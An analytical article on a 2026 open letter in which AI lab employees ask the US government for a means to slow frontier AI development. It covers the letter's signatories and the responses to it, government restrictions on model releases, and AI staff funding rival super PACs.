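The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people with very different opinions could sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous at all, but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google suspected that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would at least be better than a panicked one.

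Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the signatories were still playing down the danger. He suspected readers would take "emerging risks" to mean ordinary security failures, while many signatories meant the end of human control. He wanted them to ask for an option to stop. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, preferred Soares's wording but thought too many people would have declined to sign a letter that used the word "stop".

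### Who signed and who replied

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved on the first day, counted 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. They included Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. The total had reached 1,324 when the programmer Willison wrote about the letter a few days later.

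Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). That autumn, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and five other technology executives signed a safety agreement with Trump, according to *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網. They promised to accept independent audits and to prevent AI from getting into systems unexpectedly. Those promises address the Hugging Face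 break-in more than the letter, since audits do not limit the pace of AI development.

Other politicians wanted the companies to act first. In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the leading developers to pace their work together. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay on 12 September asking AI companies to slow their rollout of more powerful tools.

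### How the letter differed from February's

| | "We Will Not Be Divided", February | "Pacing the Frontier", July |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | Leaders of Google and OpenAI | The US government |
| Request | Keep refusing two military uses | Help create the means to slow development later |
| Executives | Received the demand | Signed it, in several cases |
| Google signatures | 573 by the third day | 191 on the first day |
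| OpenAI signatures | 93 by the third day | 330 on the first day |
| Anthropic signatures | Organisers did not invite its staff | 533 on the first day |
| Anonymous signatures | About half | About a quarter |

OpenAI employees took much less risk by signing the July letter, which their company had helped to write, than by signing the February one, which objected to terms that Altman was negotiating at the time. That probably explains some of the rise in OpenAI's signatures and the lower share of anonymous ones. Google had endorsed neither letter, and far fewer of its employees signed the second. Recruitment may account for part of that fall, since thezvi thought the July organisers had concentrated on senior people.

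The February signatories had more to lose by signing, but success might cost the July signatories more, because a real slowdown could reduce the value of their shares. Most of their colleagues did not sign. One estimate that thezvi quotes, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, is that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's signed.

No executive could grant the July request, unlike the February one, which Google's and OpenAI's leaders could have granted themselves. A reader of thezvi's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. The reader compared the July letter's signers to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and had little influence on policy.

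Both groups were trying to solve the same prisoner's dilemma. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary, much as the February organisers had wanted "shared understanding". A law that binds every company would do more, because no company could then gain by defecting. The government could not enforce coordination in February, because it was the customer asking companies to give in.

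### Whether the two campaigns are consistent

Some people joined both efforts. Alex Irpan, who signed the brief supporting Anthropic, is also on the July list. Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, who left DeepMind in October over the Pentagon contract, are on it too.

Employees who asked the government in July to restrain AI development can point out that their request was quite different from what the government did to Anthropic. Hegseth singled out the company for refusing a contract term, gave it no proper chance to respond and, in Judge Lin's view, was punishing it for speaking publicly. A law on the pace of development could apply to every company, and legislators would have to debate it in public. Employees can support such a law and still object to how the government treated Anthropic. Teddy Lee, who works at Anthropic, compared limits on AI development to road safety rules in a comment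 on the letter, writing, "Seat belts and speed limits save lives".

Defenders of the Pentagon had responded to the February letter by accusing engineers of overruling elected leaders. The July letter also answers that complaint by asking those leaders to take more responsibility. Praneet Rathi of Anthropic wrote that the "democratically elected US government" had a crucial role in any coordination.

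Officials may use a new power to halt AI training the way they used an older one. Congress wrote the supply chain law of 2010 with foreign saboteurs in mind, but Hegseth used it against an American company. Halting the training of a new model would be a much bigger threat than ending a $200 million agreement. A defence secretary might offer to let the training resume once the company agreed to allow any lawful use of its models. The official would not need to state that condition openly, because safety would provide a respectable reason for the halt.

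Nolan reports that the administration spent the two months before the letter restricting new models "with few rules or transparency". Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The signatories nevertheless asked to build on "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". thezvi read this as an attempt to win over the White House by tying the request to existing policy.

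Those restrictions are poor evidence of a vendetta against Anthropic, because officials also restricted OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and cited similar capabilities in both companies' models. The restrictions do show that a company could lose months of sales without knowing what rule it had broken.

A slowdown might also exempt the government, as California's SB 53 exempts lawful federal activity. The armed forces could then keep using the most capable models while everyone else waited. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI similarly warned in his comment on the letter that if rules cover only public models, the most advanced capabilities may move into private systems "accessible only to a select few". That prospect should alarm employees who feared in February that AI would let a small group rule without anyone's cooperation.

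Several people signed despite such doubts. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he was wary of how any government might use technology this powerful. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines thought that many proposals for a pause would give too few people control of AI, and that an emergency was the worst time to design a better one.

The two positions are compatible in principle, but in practice that depends on the law. It would have to set the same published thresholds for every developer, cover the government's own projects, and let a company challenge an order in court before the delay ruined it. Sharing control with other countries would make that control harder for one president to misuse, though the reader who mentioned the physicists doubted that the United States would share control of a military technology. The signatories specified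 none of these protections, and probably could not have done so without losing some signatures. Signatories who distrust this administration have therefore endorsed an aim whose safety depends on details that others will write.

### Political donations

Employees also tried to influence those details by funding election campaigns. Super PACs are US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, one of the largest in AI politics, opposes many state AI laws and says it wants federal rules instead. Brockman and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the couple gave a total of $50 million to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc., which supports Trump.

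Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, which backs candidates who favour stricter safety rules. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, shows that almost all of it came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who gave $200,000. Three colleagues gave $5,000 each. Cerón Uribe told WIRED that his four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

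These sums were far smaller than Brockman's. By the end of June, Guardrails Alliance had raised about $740,000 and Leading the Future about $76 million. But donating took some courage, because election records name donors and their employers, and these donors were publicly opposing their company's president. OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it had given nothing to any super PAC and that employees who donate speak only for themselves.

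Anthropic's staff gave much more, and to the same side as their chief executive, Amodei. According to Mission Local, five of them gave a total of $2.2 million to Public First, a super PAC that supports AI safeguards, and Amodei gave $1 million. The company itself gave $20 million to a related non-profit, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Kate Woolverton, a DeepMind engineer, gave Public First $250,000. Not everyone at Anthropic backed the same causes. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Brown gave $250,000 to a Republican Senate super PAC while the company was trying to improve its relations with the administration.

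The two sides spent money on opposite sides of a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan, which Alex Bores narrowly lost. Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which imposes safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him. Groups that favour safeguards spent more than $19 million for him, including money from Cerón Uribe and from Daniel Ziegler of Anthropic.

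### Why Brockman stopped giving

Leading the Future had expected another $25 million from the Brockmans in the first quarter of 2026, but it never arrived. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Brockman told staff on Slack in June that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". He wrote that he felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here".

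Curi counted the decision among the signs of researchers' influence. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) makes the stronger claim that employees forced it. Brockman's message partly supports both accounts, since he named the effect on staff as a concern. At a meeting in May, employees had also questioned OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, about the group.

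"Forced" may still be too strong a word. The money was overdue by the end of March, before that meeting, so Brockman may already have been hesitating. In a May interview he said he disagreed with some of the group's spending. OpenAI was also moving away from the group's other main backers, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, as it began supporting state safety laws, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside the company, but it had an interest in saying so. The seven employees' donations probably had little to do with the decision, because the press didn't report them until July.

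If staff complaints did stop the $25 million payment, they blocked over a hundred times as much money as the seven employees donated.

### Critics of both sides

Some critics think the argument between AI companies and the government leaves out everyone else. Scott makes this complaint about both the "open" and the "safe" camps in the industry. OpenAI helped word the July letter, which fits Scott's warning about developers helping to write their own rules. The AI Daily Brief lists regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulators, among the first objections to the letter. Another was that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

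That second objection is only partly fair. A company can stop its own work but not its rivals', and Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed, noted that antitrust law makes it harder for companies to agree on a slowdown. The worry about capture is harder to answer. The February signatories would have left two companies to decide what the Pentagon could do with their models, and the July signatories did not say who besides companies and governments should help set the pace. Some of the July signatories clearly wanted more, including Francesca Surraco of Anthropic, who said the risks were too serious "to be left to voluntary industry commitments alone" and called for binding regulation.

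*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Micah Lasher, who beat Bores in Manhattan, rejected both OpenAI and Anthropic in his victory speech and promised to regulate them. Voters who wanted strict rules for AI companies could therefore support a candidate neither company's allies had paid to elect.
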